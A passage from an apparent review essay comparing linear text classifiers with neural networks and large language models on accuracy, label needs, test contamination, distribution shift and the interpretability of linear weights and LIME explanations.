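| WOS-5736 | field of scientific abstracts | 201 | 91.7 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
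| Reuters90 | topic of news stories | 171 | 41.5 | 41.9 | 41.5 |

On the newsgroup posts and the scientific abstracts, logistic regression beat RoBERTa and came within about a point of Llama. Logistic regression and Llama tied on Reuters90, but that tie has a different meaning because all the models did badly there. Reuters90 has 90 categories of very unequal size, which macro-F1 weights equally. The linear support vector machine scored only 33.2, 8 points below both logistic regression and Llama.

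### Topic, opinion and length

A text usually contains many words that indicate its topic. A newsgroup post about hockey may mention a team, a goal, a rink and the playoffs, and each word adds to the score for hockey wherever it appears. If one of those words was missing from the training data, the others make up for it. A sentence from a film review, however, may contain only one word of opinion, and a "not" or "hardly" elsewhere in the sentence can reverse its meaning.

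For a related reason, questions are hard for a linear model to classify. It learns nothing about the word "painter" from labelled questions that begin "What actor", while a pretrained network starts with similar embeddings for "actor" and "painter".

This fits the results of Cunha and colleagues only roughly. Llama's average lead over logistic regression is 8.8 points on the 13 topic datasets and 15.0 on the nine sentiment datasets. Text length separates the datasets better. The lead is 18.1 points on the nine datasets whose texts average fewer than 30 words, and 6.6 on the 13 with longer texts. The gap is under 5 points on the Yelp reviews in the table, which are full of opinions but long enough to repeat them. TREC, which counts as a topic task, has one of the largest gaps.

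The sentiment average also rests on less evidence than it seems to, because at least five of the nine datasets consist of sentences from film reviews, and two of those have the same number of texts, 10,662. If the hospital wanted to classify long discharge letters by medical specialty, the results on abstracts and newsgroup posts would be a better guide than those on film reviews.

Results are similar on *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of library-catalogue tasks. TF-IDF ranked first at recognizing a text's register (its style of language) and third at sorting texts into 21 subjects. Models with at least 335 million parameters ranked second, fourth, seventh and fifteenth on the subject task, so size did not reliably predict rank.

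### How strong were the linear models?

A comparison can exaggerate the accuracy gap by using a poor linear model. Cunha and colleagues describe their features as TF-IDF and don't mention bigrams, which would let a linear model learn a weight for "not bad". For logistic regression, they also tried only fairly strong penalties on large weights.

Results on TREC suggest how much such choices can matter. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) trained logistic regression on single words and bigrams, with a much weaker penalty. It scored 89.1 on TREC, 20 points more than in the earlier study. Their best neural model, a fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder, scored 97.1. The gap between the linear and neural models was therefore 8 points, compared with the 27 that Cunha and colleagues found.

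Bigrams may not account for all of the difference, because Iqbal and colleagues used the 500 official test questions, while the earlier study rotated through all 5,952. The penalty is probably not the main cause. In the earlier study, the linear support vector machine also scored under 69, although the researchers tried much weaker penalties for it. Preprocessing may also have contributed, since many developers delete common words such as "who", "where" and "how" before training. This does little harm when a model sorts news by topic, but those words are the best clues to what a question asks for.

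On AG News, a set of short news items in four categories, BERT's lead over a linear model shrank from about 20 points to about 2 once the linear model had enough examples to learn from. Clavié and Alphonsus (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Baseline*, reported 75.3% accuracy for the best support vector machine and 95.2% for BERT, but they took the first figure from a comparison of classifiers for small datasets. With the full dataset, the linear support vector machine of Cunha and colleagues reached a macro-F1 of 91.8 and their BERT 93.9. Accuracy and macro-F1 are nearly the same here because the four categories are equal in size.

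The neural models also had handicaps. Cunha and colleagues gave the large language models only the first 256 tokens of each text, or about 190 English words, and compressed their weights to fit on one graphics card. Neither limit is likely to matter for a ten-word question. But on long texts, the linear models may have done well partly because they used the whole document, while the language models received only its beginning.

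### Legal documents and badly configured networks

Court judgments are much longer still, and linear models achieved some of their best results on the older legal benchmark LexGLUE. It has six classification tasks. Two are based on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and models predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the court found had been violated (task A) or which alleged violations it considered (task B). The other four cover US Supreme Court opinions, European Union laws, contract provisions and unfair terms of service.

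Lin and colleagues noticed that the benchmark's creators had paid little attention to their own linear model, although it was competitive on four of the six tasks. They reran linear support vector machines and BERT. The table gives micro-F1; the first two columns of scores come from the creators and the last two from the rerun.

| Task | Linear | Best encoder | Linear with thresholds | BERT, default settings |
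|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights A | 64.5 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Human rights B | 74.6 | 80.4 | 76.1 | 69.8 |
| Supreme Court | 78.2 | 76.6 | 78.9 | 67.1 |
| EU laws | 71.3 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 70.8 |
| Contract provisions | 87.2 | 88.3 | 86.2 | 87.0 |
| Terms of service | 95.4 | 96.0 | 95.1 | 95.4 |

In results from the benchmark's creators, the linear model, a support vector machine, beat every encoder on Supreme Court opinions, including two pretrained on legal texts. It lost clearly on the human-rights cases and narrowly on the rest. Clavié and Alphonsus trained their own support vector machine on the same benchmark and scored 74.4 on the Supreme Court task, which would put the encoders ahead there too. The ranking on that task therefore depends on which of the two support vector machines is used.

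The thresholds in the table correct a problem with rare labels. A linear classifier for several labels normally assigns a label when its score is above zero. If only 2% of the cases involve a certain article, the classifier makes few training errors by giving almost every case a negative score, so it misses most of the 2%. Suppose the cases that do involve the article typically score −0.3 and the others −0.8 or less. Lowering the threshold for that label to −0.5 assigns it to the first group but not the second. Lin and colleagues chose each label's threshold by cross-validation on the training data.

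Adjusting the linear model's cut-off for each label changed no word weights, but it raised macro-F1 on human-rights task A from 53.1 to 64.9, just above the benchmark's reported score of 63.6 for BERT. On EU laws, which have 100 possible labels, the linear model then scored higher than all the encoders. The comparison somewhat favours the linear model, because developers can also adjust a neural model's cut-offs label by label, and those of the encoders in the table were not adjusted.

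The last column shows Lin and colleagues' results from running BERT as many practitioners would. By default, BERT processed only the first 512 tokens of each judgment, and it did worse than the linear model with thresholds on four of the six tasks. The benchmark's creators had instead cut the longest documents into up to 64 segments, run BERT on each and combined the results with a second transformer. Lin and colleagues reproduced the higher scores when they did the same.

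On the Supreme Court task, Longformer and BigBird, two encoders designed to process longer documents, scored about 73, still less than the linear model. All these encoders are several years old, and current language models can process a whole judgment at once, so the results don't show that a linear model would beat current models.

Configuration errors still occur, however. Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026), in *NEPSEE*, classified the sentiment of Nepali sentences from tweets by public figures. Three Nepali versions of BERT lacked a settings file, so the standard software treated the script's vowel signs as accents and deleted them, along with a mark that suppresses a vowel. This removed about 45% of the combining marks before the text reached the network. NepBERTa, the best of the three on intact text, had a macro-F1 of 79.3 with this default and 87.7 with the marks restored. The best TF-IDF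 model had 76.6. A developer who missed the fault would have seen a lead of 2.7 points instead of 11.1, and would have concluded that a neural model was hardly worth the extra effort.

### The number of labelled examples

Pretrained networks should have the largest advantage over linear models when labels are few. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured this on short messages like those a support desk receives. They fine-tuned Laya, an encoder with about 395 million parameters already trained to choose among options, and compared it with logistic regression on words, phrases and short strings of characters. With 143 labelled messages, Laya was 21 points more accurate (74.3% against about 53%). The lead fell to 9 points with 564 messages and 4 points with 1,413. With all 2,818, it was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance. To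 reach 82% accuracy, Laya needed about 860 messages and the linear model about 1,450.

These messages were probably easier to classify than real ones. A language model wrote each message to fit a given answer, a second pass discarded any message whose answer it could not recover, and the test messages came from the same generator. This process would tend to remove ambiguous and badly written messages, on which a network might still be more accurate than a linear model.

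On human-written text, more labels don't always close the gap. When Cunha and colleagues sorted 335,018 Yelp reviews into six classes, Llama was still 10 points ahead of logistic regression, and on 860,424 medical abstracts it was 6 points ahead. Rare words are no longer much of an obstacle with so many examples, so the remaining gap more likely reflects information that single words don't carry.

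Neural models can also perform badly when the training set is very small. In the Nepali study, NepBERTa trained on 224 sentences scored 83.3, more than the TF-IDF model trained on all 2,235. But IndicBERTv2, an encoder for Indian languages that did almost as well as NepBERTa on the full data, scored only 48.1 with the same 224 sentences. Baral and colleagues raised its score to 83.8 by training it on a quarter of the data. A developer with a few hundred labels therefore has reason to try more than one encoder and repeat the training from different random starting points.

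Scarce labels matter for a single category as well as for a whole dataset. Roszczyk and colleagues sorted 11,879 IT support tickets into problems, requests and changes. Fine-tuned BERT was over 99% accurate. Naive Bayes, which also adds up evidence from words but estimates each word's evidence separately, was about 94% accurate. The gap was wider for change tickets, the rarest class, of which naive Bayes found only 55% in its best run.

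It raised no false alarms on that class, so a lower cut-off might have recovered many of the tickets it missed. The study also did not include logistic regression, which usually does better than naive Bayes. Even so, a hospital looking for rare cases should compare the models on those cases, at a cut-off it would use.

### Against a model that needs no labels

Many organizations have no labelled texts and must choose between collecting some to train a linear model and giving a language model instructions. Iqbal and colleagues estimated how many labelled texts a trained classifier needs to outperform Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option the user lists. They trained logistic regression and DeBERTa on increasing numbers of labelled texts, and counted a model as ahead only when its lead over Jev was too large to be due to chance.

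| Task | Jev, no labels | Logistic regression, all labels | DeBERTa, all labels | Labels for logistic regression to overtake Jev | Labels for DeBERTa to overtake Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, 3 classes | 51.4 | 64.5 | 70.3 | 500–1,000 | 100–250 |
| Financial sentiment, 3 classes | 75.2 | 69.3 | 87.0 | not reached | 250–500 |
| Question type (TREC), 6 classes | 92.2 | 89.1 | 97.1 | not reached | 1,000–2,500 |
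| Home-assistant requests, 64 classes | 90.8 | 90.0 | 93.9 | not reached | 2,500–5,000 |
| General requests, 150 classes | 97.8 | 95.0 | 98.0 | not reached | not reached |

Logistic regression overtook Jev in macro-F1 only on hate speech. On the other four tasks it scored lower even when trained on all the available labels, about 3,000 to 15,000 depending on the task, though on home-assistant requests it was less than a point behind. In the two tasks with many classes, every system chose from only 18 to 22 options, which always included the right one. Sorting a request into one of all 150 classes would be harder.

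Hate speech is probably different because people disagree about where offensive language ends and hate speech begins. Thousands of labels show where the annotators put that boundary, which the instructions describe in only a sentence. Jev and two similar models gave hate speech an average probability of 44% to 58%, but the annotators used that label for only 31% of the texts. A hospital could have the same problem if its definition of "at risk" differs from the ordinary meaning.

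Frontier language models, tested in October 2026 without any training examples, did better still in the Nepali study. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.6 at classifying sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and two Gemini models scored 89.1 and 88.2. The best TF-IDF model, trained on 2,235 labelled sentences, was 13 points behind Claude. Fine-tuned NepBERTa was 1.9 points behind Claude, a difference that could be due to chance.

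When Baral and colleagues classified sentiment into five degrees instead of three, Claude scored 83.8, the best encoder 73.4 and the TF-IDF model 63.3. The training set contained just 14 sentences that both annotators had called strongly negative, which is very few for any trained model to learn from. The researchers had also dropped 1,704 sentences because the annotators disagreed on whether they were positive, neutral or negative, and including them would have lowered all the scores.

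Earlier evidence favored trained models. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) covers 32 datasets in eight languages and reports that, with plenty of labels, logistic regression on embeddings did much better than zero-shot classification, except on sentiment, where zero-shot models did better. Language models have improved a good deal since then. Also, a linear model built on embeddings benefits from pretraining but lacks readable weights.

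How many labeled examples it takes for a linear text model to be the better choice depends on the categories. A few hundred may be enough if the categories follow a local convention that is hard to put into instructions, but several thousand may be too few if they follow the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Test texts that a model has seen before

Large language models are pretrained on huge collections of text, often from the web, which may include a public benchmark's test texts and even their labels. A model that has memorized them will score higher on the benchmark than it would on new text. A linear model has no pretraining, so it can benefit only if its own training examples include copies of the test texts.

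Iqbal and colleagues found a case that shows how large the effect can be. A version of Nimble, another model for choosing among options, was trained on 2,676 synthetic examples and had a macro-F1 of 87.2 on TREC. A later version, whose developers had added public TREC questions to its training data, scored 96.3. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model was trained on the test questions, since training on other questions from the same source would also help. But anyone who mistook the later version for a zero-shot model would have seen it beat logistic regression by 7 points, although the version trained without those questions was 2 points behind.

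More than half of the test texts for home-assistant requests, 614 of 1,076, also appear in another public dataset. Every system scored 2 to 6 points lower on the remaining 462. These texts may be harder, since memorization does not readily explain why the linear model's score fell too.

One way to check for memorization is to compare a model's results on old datasets with its results on datasets published after its training data ended. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) makes this comparison on tabular data rather than text, using 24 established datasets and eight new ones. If a language model does much better relative to a conventional method on the old datasets than on the new ones, memorization is a likely reason. In the Nepali study, which does cover text, no model could have learned the labels beforehand because annotators produced them for that study. The neural models' lead of 11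 to 13 points there is good evidence that their advantage on short opinionated texts is real.

Most of the datasets in the comparison by Cunha and colleagues have been public for many years, so Llama may have seen them in training, which could explain some of its lead. It probably does not explain all of it, because RoBERTa was trained on much less text and had most of the same lead.

### When the text changes

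All the comparisons so far tested models on texts from the same source as the training examples. In practice, a classifier will also be used on texts unlike those examples, such as when doctors adopt new abbreviations, a second hospital sends its notes, or a new kind of patient arrives.

In the mildest kind of distribution shift, only the proportions of the categories change. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a bank where complaints rise from 10% to 40% of messages after an outage. They simulated such changes by resampling their test sets and tested whether the models' confidence still matched their accuracy. Moderate changes made little difference to most models. Under strong changes, neither family was consistently more fragile. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy grew more for the linear model than for Jev on two of the five tasks, and more for Jev than for DeBERTa on all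 five.

Changes in wording are more serious. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built a Polish classifier for five kinds of harmful text: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They fine-tuned an encoder with 124 million parameters and compared it with logistic regression on words, bigrams and short strings of characters. On familiar text, the encoder's macro-F1 was 91.1 and the linear model's was 86.8. Most of the training texts were ordinary statements. On 520 prompts that instruct a chatbot to produce something harmful, the encoder scored 49.6 and the linear model 46.2.

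The encoder kept 3.4 points of its 4.3-point lead, but both models lost about 41 points. For a buyer, that loss matters more than which model was ahead.

The second gap is a rough estimate, partly because the researchers chose the two models' cut-offs on different sets of texts. Also, about 97% of the new prompts involve crime, so the other categories contain few examples, yet each of the five categories counts equally in macro-F1. Micro-F1, which pools all decisions, shows a gap of 13.6 points (77.8 against 64.2), but it is a poor measure on these prompts because a program that labelled every prompt as crime and nothing else would score about 91.

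Much of the encoder's loss came from its cut-offs. It still ranked harmful prompts well but gave them low probabilities. When the researchers adjusted its probabilities and cut-offs using some of the new prompts, its macro-F1 on the rest rose to 69.9. They did not adjust the linear model in the same way, so the gap between the two after adjustment is unknown. Because the new prompts included almost no safe text, the adjusted encoder flagged every safe input as crime, which made it unusable in practice.

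Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the opposite on fake news. The dataset, on which published classifiers routinely exceed 98% accuracy, combines articles from Reuters with articles from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. A model can therefore label an article correctly by recognizing its publisher. Verma removed the most obvious giveaways, such as the name Reuters and duplicate articles, and trained a linear model and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the same documents. On familiar text, DistilBERT had an F1 of 99.9 and the linear model about 98.

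Verma trained a linear model and DistilBERT mainly on articles about US politics and tested them on other subjects, chiefly world news. He compared them by average precision, which doesn't depend on a cut-off and is 100 when a model ranks every fake article above every genuine one. The linear model lost 5.2 points and DistilBERT lost 12.9. When the proportions of fake and genuine articles were the same as in training, the linear model's F1 was 94.3 and DistilBERT's was 68.9. DistilBERT had scored 99.95 on validation articles about the familiar subjects, so its developers could not have foreseen the drop from the usual test results.

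Verma's explanation is that the more powerful model had learned the publishers' style more thoroughly. This would also account for the different result in Polish, where the labels described the texts' content. Much of what the encoder had learned about Polish therefore still applied to the new prompts. In the fake-news data, a model that learned more about the training articles mostly learned more about their publishers. Two studies are too few to establish this explanation, but they do show that neither family always does better on unfamiliar text.

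How much accuracy the models lost also depended on how the text changed. They lost almost none when Verma trained them on earlier articles and tested them on later ones from the same collection. But neither the linear model nor the network had learned to recognize false claims. When he tested them on short political statements rated by a fact-checking organization, they ranked a false statement as more likely to be fake than a true one only 54% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

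The model that scores best on familiar text can do worse on unfamiliar text. Górski and colleagues trained two variants of their encoder with standard refinements. The first gave rare categories more weight, and the second averaged the embeddings of all the tokens. Both scored slightly higher than the original on validation text, 91.4 against 91.1. On the new prompts the original scored 69.9, the first variant 65.6 and the second 60.6, the reverse of their order on validation text. To learn which classifier will stay accurate on unfamiliar notes, the hospital would have to label some notes from a ward or period not represented in either model's training data and compare the two on those.

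## What the weights of a linear model reveal

A hospital can find out how a classifier will behave on an unfamiliar ward by labelling notes from that ward. If the classifier is a linear text model, the hospital can also read its weights and work out how changing the words in any note would change the note's score. Defenders of linear models see this as their main advantage. Critics reply that readers regularly draw conclusions that the weights do not support.

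### What deleting a word does to the score

If a linear model works on raw counts, each occurrence of a word changes the score by the same amount in every text. A word with a weight of 0.8 that occurs twice adds 1.6 to the score. Deleting both occurrences removes that 1.6 and reduces the odds of the class (its probability divided by the probability against it) by a factor of e^1.6, or about 5. The hospital therefore knows in advance how the model will treat that word in new notes. The same is true of TF-IDF values, provided that the software doesn't divide each row by its length.

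If it does, deleting a word shortens the row and makes all the remaining values larger. In "care not bad", the word "not" contributed 0.72 to a score of 1.96. Deleting it leaves "care bad", which has the same row as "bad care", so the new score is −0.5 + (3.0 × 0.79) + (0.2 × 0.61) = 1.99. The score rises slightly even though the deleted word had a positive weight, because "bad" now counts for more. For a deleted word with weight w and value x, the new score is

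z′ = b + (z − b − wx) / √(1 − x²)

The calculation is still exact, and a program can list the effect of every possible deletion from a note. But the effect of deleting "not" now depends on the other words in the text. In a model with bigrams, deleting "not" also removes "care not" and "not bad" and creates "care bad", so the calculation must also include the weights of those three bigrams.

### Finding a false cue by reading

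Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a logistic regression model on the words of 10,662 sentences from film reviews. The words with large positive weights included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews, so his name often appears alongside praise in the training data. If he made a bad film, his name would still raise the score of every review that mentioned him. The word "seagal", the surname of an actor in martial-arts films, had a larger negative weight than "failure".

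Anyone reading the weights can find this problem just by noticing the name. Such cues were common. Two annotators sorted the words with the largest weights into genuine and spurious, and seldom disagreed. They judged 90 of 264 words from the film reviews to be spurious, and 119 of 219 from a set of book reviews.

Removing the spurious words lowered the model's overall performance. On sentences where the cue misleads, such as a negative sentence about Spielberg, the model became up to 20% better at ranking positive sentences above negative ones, but it became about 20% worse on sentences where the cue helps, which were more common. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would have kept "spielberg" in the model.

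Other words are harder to judge. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used a linear support vector machine to detect fake reviews of Chicago hotels. Half of their 1,600 reviews came from a travel site, and paid workers who had imagined a stay wrote the rest. The word "Chicago" counted as strong evidence of a fake. A plausible reason is that people who imagine a visit name the city, while real guests name particular places. Without that explanation, the weight looks as arbitrary as the one for "spielberg". The researchers asked 16 students to think aloud as they learned to spot fakes. All 12 who learned from examples with highlighted words were confused about why the model associated those words with fake or genuine reviews.

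A developer who deleted every odd-looking word would therefore lose some real evidence, but that evidence might not hold elsewhere. Someone reviewing a New York hotel might mention "Chicago" only to compare the stay with another trip.

### Useful words that carry no information

A word can also have a large weight without being evidence for or against the class. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal example with two features:

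x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Here s is the signal the model should recover, and d is a disturbance unrelated to it. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives s exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The two features look equally important, although x₂ alone is useless for predicting s.

The same thing can happen with words. Suppose clinicians write the word "suicide" once in the notes of patients at risk. Some wards also use a template with the heading "suicide screening" for every patient, at risk or not. The four possible kinds of note are equally common:

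| Template | Patient at risk | "suicide" | "screening" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A model that counts only "suicide" gives the second and third kinds of note the same score, so it classifies at most 75% of the notes correctly. Adding a weight of −1 on "screening" makes it classify all of them correctly. "Screening" appears in the notes of half of the patients at risk and half of the others, but a psychiatrist who saw its negative weight might conclude that patients whose notes mention screening are at lower risk.

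The weight of a suppressor can even be larger than that of the informative feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the best weights for a case in which both features contain random noise:

w₂ / w₁ = −c × σ₁ / σ₂

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and σ₁ and σ₂ are its standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and twice as much noise in the first feature as in the second, the uninformative feature gets a weight 1.6 times as large as the informative one, with the opposite sign.

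*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023), by Wilming, Budding and colleagues, gives a medical example. The normal level of a blood marker might differ between men and women, even though a disease is equally common in both. A good model would use the patient's sex to correct the marker, and a doctor who saw the weight on sex could wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. According to the paper, such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. The evidence in both papers comes from constructed data, so it is unclear how many large weights in real text models belong to suppressors.

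"Spielberg" and "screening" both look out of place in a list of weights. Removing "spielberg" makes the model more reliable on new films, but removing "screening" would raise the apparent risk of every patient on a ward that uses the template. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to count how often each word occurs in the labelled texts. "Spielberg" is more common in favourable reviews, while "screening" is equally common in both classes.

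### Patterns in place of weights

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, proposed a more general remedy, which they developed for recordings of brain activity. It replaces each weight with a measure of how the feature varies with the model's score z:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, z) / Var(z)

The covariance in the numerator is positive if the feature and the score tend to rise together, and zero if they have no linear relation. The list of these values for all features is the model's activation pattern. For the four kinds of note in the table, the pattern is 1 for "suicide" and 0 for "screening", which matches what the words indicate about the patients. The calculation needs only the weights and a representative set of texts, and it is quick even for 50,000 words.

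Whether to look at the pattern or the weights depends on what one wants to know. For a surgeon deciding which brain tissue to remove, the pattern is the better guide because it shows more reliably where a function originates. Engineers building a device that lets a paralysed person communicate through brain signals mainly need accurate readings, which weights that cancel noise provide.

The pattern is a poor guide to how the model will score an edited text. Deleting "screening" from a note raises the score by 1, although the word's pattern value is 0. The pattern would still be positive for "spielberg", because the name is associated with favourable reviews in the data.

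A suppressor does not always get a pattern value of exactly zero. If a penalty on large weights had left the hospital's weights at 0.8 for "suicide" and −0.6 for "screening", the pattern value of "screening" would be a fifth of that of "suicide". This value would describe the model correctly, because the model would no longer cancel the template completely and would give somewhat higher scores on the wards that use it.

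### How words share their weight

Words that tend to occur together cause a different problem, because the data don't determine how much weight each should get. Suppose "shortness" and "breath" occur in exactly the same notes, always once each, and that the two together should add 2.0 to the score. The table shows three ways to divide the weight and the size of two common penalties for each. L1 is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 is the sum of their squares.

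| Weight of "shortness" | Weight of "breath" | Sum | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |

All three models give every such note the same score, but a reader would think that "breath" was irrelevant in the first, a warning sign in the second and reassuring in the third. The L2 penalty is smallest for the equal split. The L1 penalty is the same for the first two models, and in practice small chance differences in the training data often determine which of two similar words keeps its weight. A developer who retrains the model on slightly different notes may therefore find different words at the top of the list, even if the predictions have hardly changed.

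A weight can have a surprising sign when its feature overlaps with others in the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used a linear model of apartment prices that gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms. The model already counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately, so the negative weight doesn't mean that extra rooms make apartments cheaper.

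A false cue can also be hard to spot when its weight is spread across many words. If one ward ends all its notes with the same 20-word sentence, that sentence could add 2.0 to the score through 20 weights of 0.1 each. Wang and Culotta looked only at the 366 film-review words with weights above 1.0 in absolute value. They found "spielberg" this way, but a similar search would miss the ward's sentence.

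Many small weights can together matter more than a few large ones, even in a single note. If a note has 200 different words with equal values, length normalization makes each value 1/√200, or about 0.07. Five words with weights of 2.0 then contribute 0.7 to the score, while the other 195, with weights of 0.1, contribute 1.4. A list of the top five words would leave out two-thirds of the evidence. Reading every weight in the model is hardly practical either, since 50,000 weights at five seconds each would take about 70 hours.

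Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that even the shorter list of words left by an L1 penalty can contain suppressors. A word like "screening" keeps a nonzero weight if the model's predictions would be less accurate without it.

### The model and the world

Much of this dispute comes from confusing what the model computes with which words are linked to the outcome among real patients. The weights show what the model computes, but they may not show those links. Haufe and colleagues (2026) argue that supposedly interpretable models share this limitation with post-hoc explanations of neural networks, and that nobody can interpret either kind of model without knowing how the features in its training data relate to one another.

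Defenders of linear models can accept this and reply that they never claimed the weights explain suicide. The weight of −1 on "screening" correctly describes the calculation, which is what a patient who disputes a score needs to know. It would be a mistake to read the weight as a fact about patients, just as the salary study that Breiman criticized read a weight on gender as a fact about a university. An analyst who wants to know about patients can compute the patterns from the same weights and the training notes. The critics grant that a model with few features leaves less to investigate.

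Some questions about a linear model, such as whether it uses the patient's sex, require the data as well as the weights. Changing "he" to "she" in a single note may change the score. Across all patients, however, the scores may be unrelated to sex, because the weight on "she" cancels a difference that another word introduced. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about hiring. If a model has a weight on a protected attribute such as race, the weights alone don't show whether the model exploits that attribute or removes its influence from other features.

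### Do people understand a model they can see?

Exact weights could still be of little use to the people who work with the model. Several experiments have tested this, two of them on the fake hotel reviews. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) trained a logistic regression model that classified 87.8% of the reviews correctly, compared with about 60% for people. Participants guessed how the model would label a review, then tried to change that label by editing the review without altering the experience it described. One group saw the words shaded according to their weights during the practice rounds, and the other saw no weights.

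| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed the model's label | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Changed the label, practice rounds | 8.2% | 36.7% |
| Changed the label, test rounds (no weights on screen) | 15.0% | 16.0% |

Guessing at random would have been right half the time, so neither group learned to predict the model. The participants who had seen the weights lowered the model's confidence by 3 points more in the test rounds, but this difference was barely distinguishable from chance. The test was also demanding, because participants always guessed before they saw any weights and had to rely on what they remembered from about 20 examples. With the weights in front of them, participants were more than four times as successful at changing the label, which suggests that weights are more useful to consult during a task than to learn from beforehand.

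Lai and colleagues tested whether weights help people recognize fake reviews. After a short tutorial, participants classified about 60% of reviews correctly. Accuracy rose to about 70% when the ten most important words appeared in red or green, depending on the sign of their weights. Highlights from the linear model helped more than highlights from BERT, although BERT was the more accurate classifier (90.9% against 86.3%). Most people would still have done better to accept the linear model's answers, since only 26 of the 320 participants who saw coloured highlights beat it. Some of the improvement may also have come from counting colours, because the model probably classified a review with mostly red words as fake.

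The largest experiments used apartment prices rather than text. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 3,800 people online and showed them a linear model's price predictions for New York apartments. The model had either two features or eight, and only some participants saw its weights, but the predictions were the same in every group. People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing what it would predict, and those who saw all eight weights were the worst. Seeing the simpler model's weights did not make people follow its predictions more closely, although most would have benefited from doing so.

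The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, participants who could see this weight corrected the error less than those who could not. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who were warned that the layout was unusual.

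*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) had people predict bicycle demand with the help of a model. The average error was 108.75 for those who could see how the model worked and 115.90 for those who could not, a difference that could be due to chance.

None of these participants were doctors or lawyers judging cases in their own field, and the apartment models had at most eight weights. But a busy clinician, like the online workers, judges one case after another with little time to study the model. The weights may be most useful to an analyst who examines the model before anyone uses it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, designed the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms after seeing from the weights that the model would overprice it.

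## Whether explanations of neural predictions can be relied on

A neural network has no single weight for the word "bad" that an analyst could look up before designing a test. Post-hoc explanations are meant to provide similar information, but they help the hospital only if they are faithful to how the network makes its predictions, and researchers disagree about how to test faithfulness.

### How LIME explains one text

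Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works with any classifier, because it only needs to run the classifier on altered copies of a text. For a hospital comment, the software goes through four steps:

1. It makes several thousand versions of the comment (5,000 by default), each with some words deleted at random.
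2. It runs the network on every version and records the probability of "complaint".
3. It gives each version a weight, which is larger the fewer words are missing.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present, and lists the words with the largest coefficients.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, give the formula for the weight of a version that lacks s of the comment's d different words:

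weight = exp[−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²)]

The bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default. With this value, a version missing a tenth of the words has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has 0.50, and one missing nine-tenths has 0.02.

LIME produces a small word-weight model that applies to one comment only. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that when the classifier is linear, LIME gives each word roughly its learned weight times its TF-IDF value. This is the contribution a person would calculate by hand, so LIME works in the simplest case.

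LIME can also expose a false cue, much as reading weights can. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a nonlinear support vector machine to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but the words LIME listed for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues then found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and that 99% of those were about atheism.

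The method assumes that, for texts close to the original, the network behaves roughly like a sum of separate word effects. Negation breaks this assumption. Suppose a network gives these probabilities for the comment "not bad" and its shorter versions (the values are invented):

| Version | Probability of complaint |
|---|---|
| not bad | 0.10 |
| bad | 0.90 |
| not | 0.40 |
| (empty) | 0.30 |

For simplicity, suppose the software uses each version once. If all four count equally, the best-fitting linear model gives "bad" a coefficient of +0.15 and "not" a coefficient of −0.35. With the default bandwidth, the empty version has almost no weight, and the coefficients become −0.30 and −0.80. "Bad" changes from evidence for a complaint to evidence against one, although the network is the same.

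The first value averages the effect of "bad" over versions of the comment with and without "not", while the second is its effect in the comment as written. A reader who sees only one value can't tell which it is. Mardaoui and Garreau saw the same reversal in an experiment, where the coefficient of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

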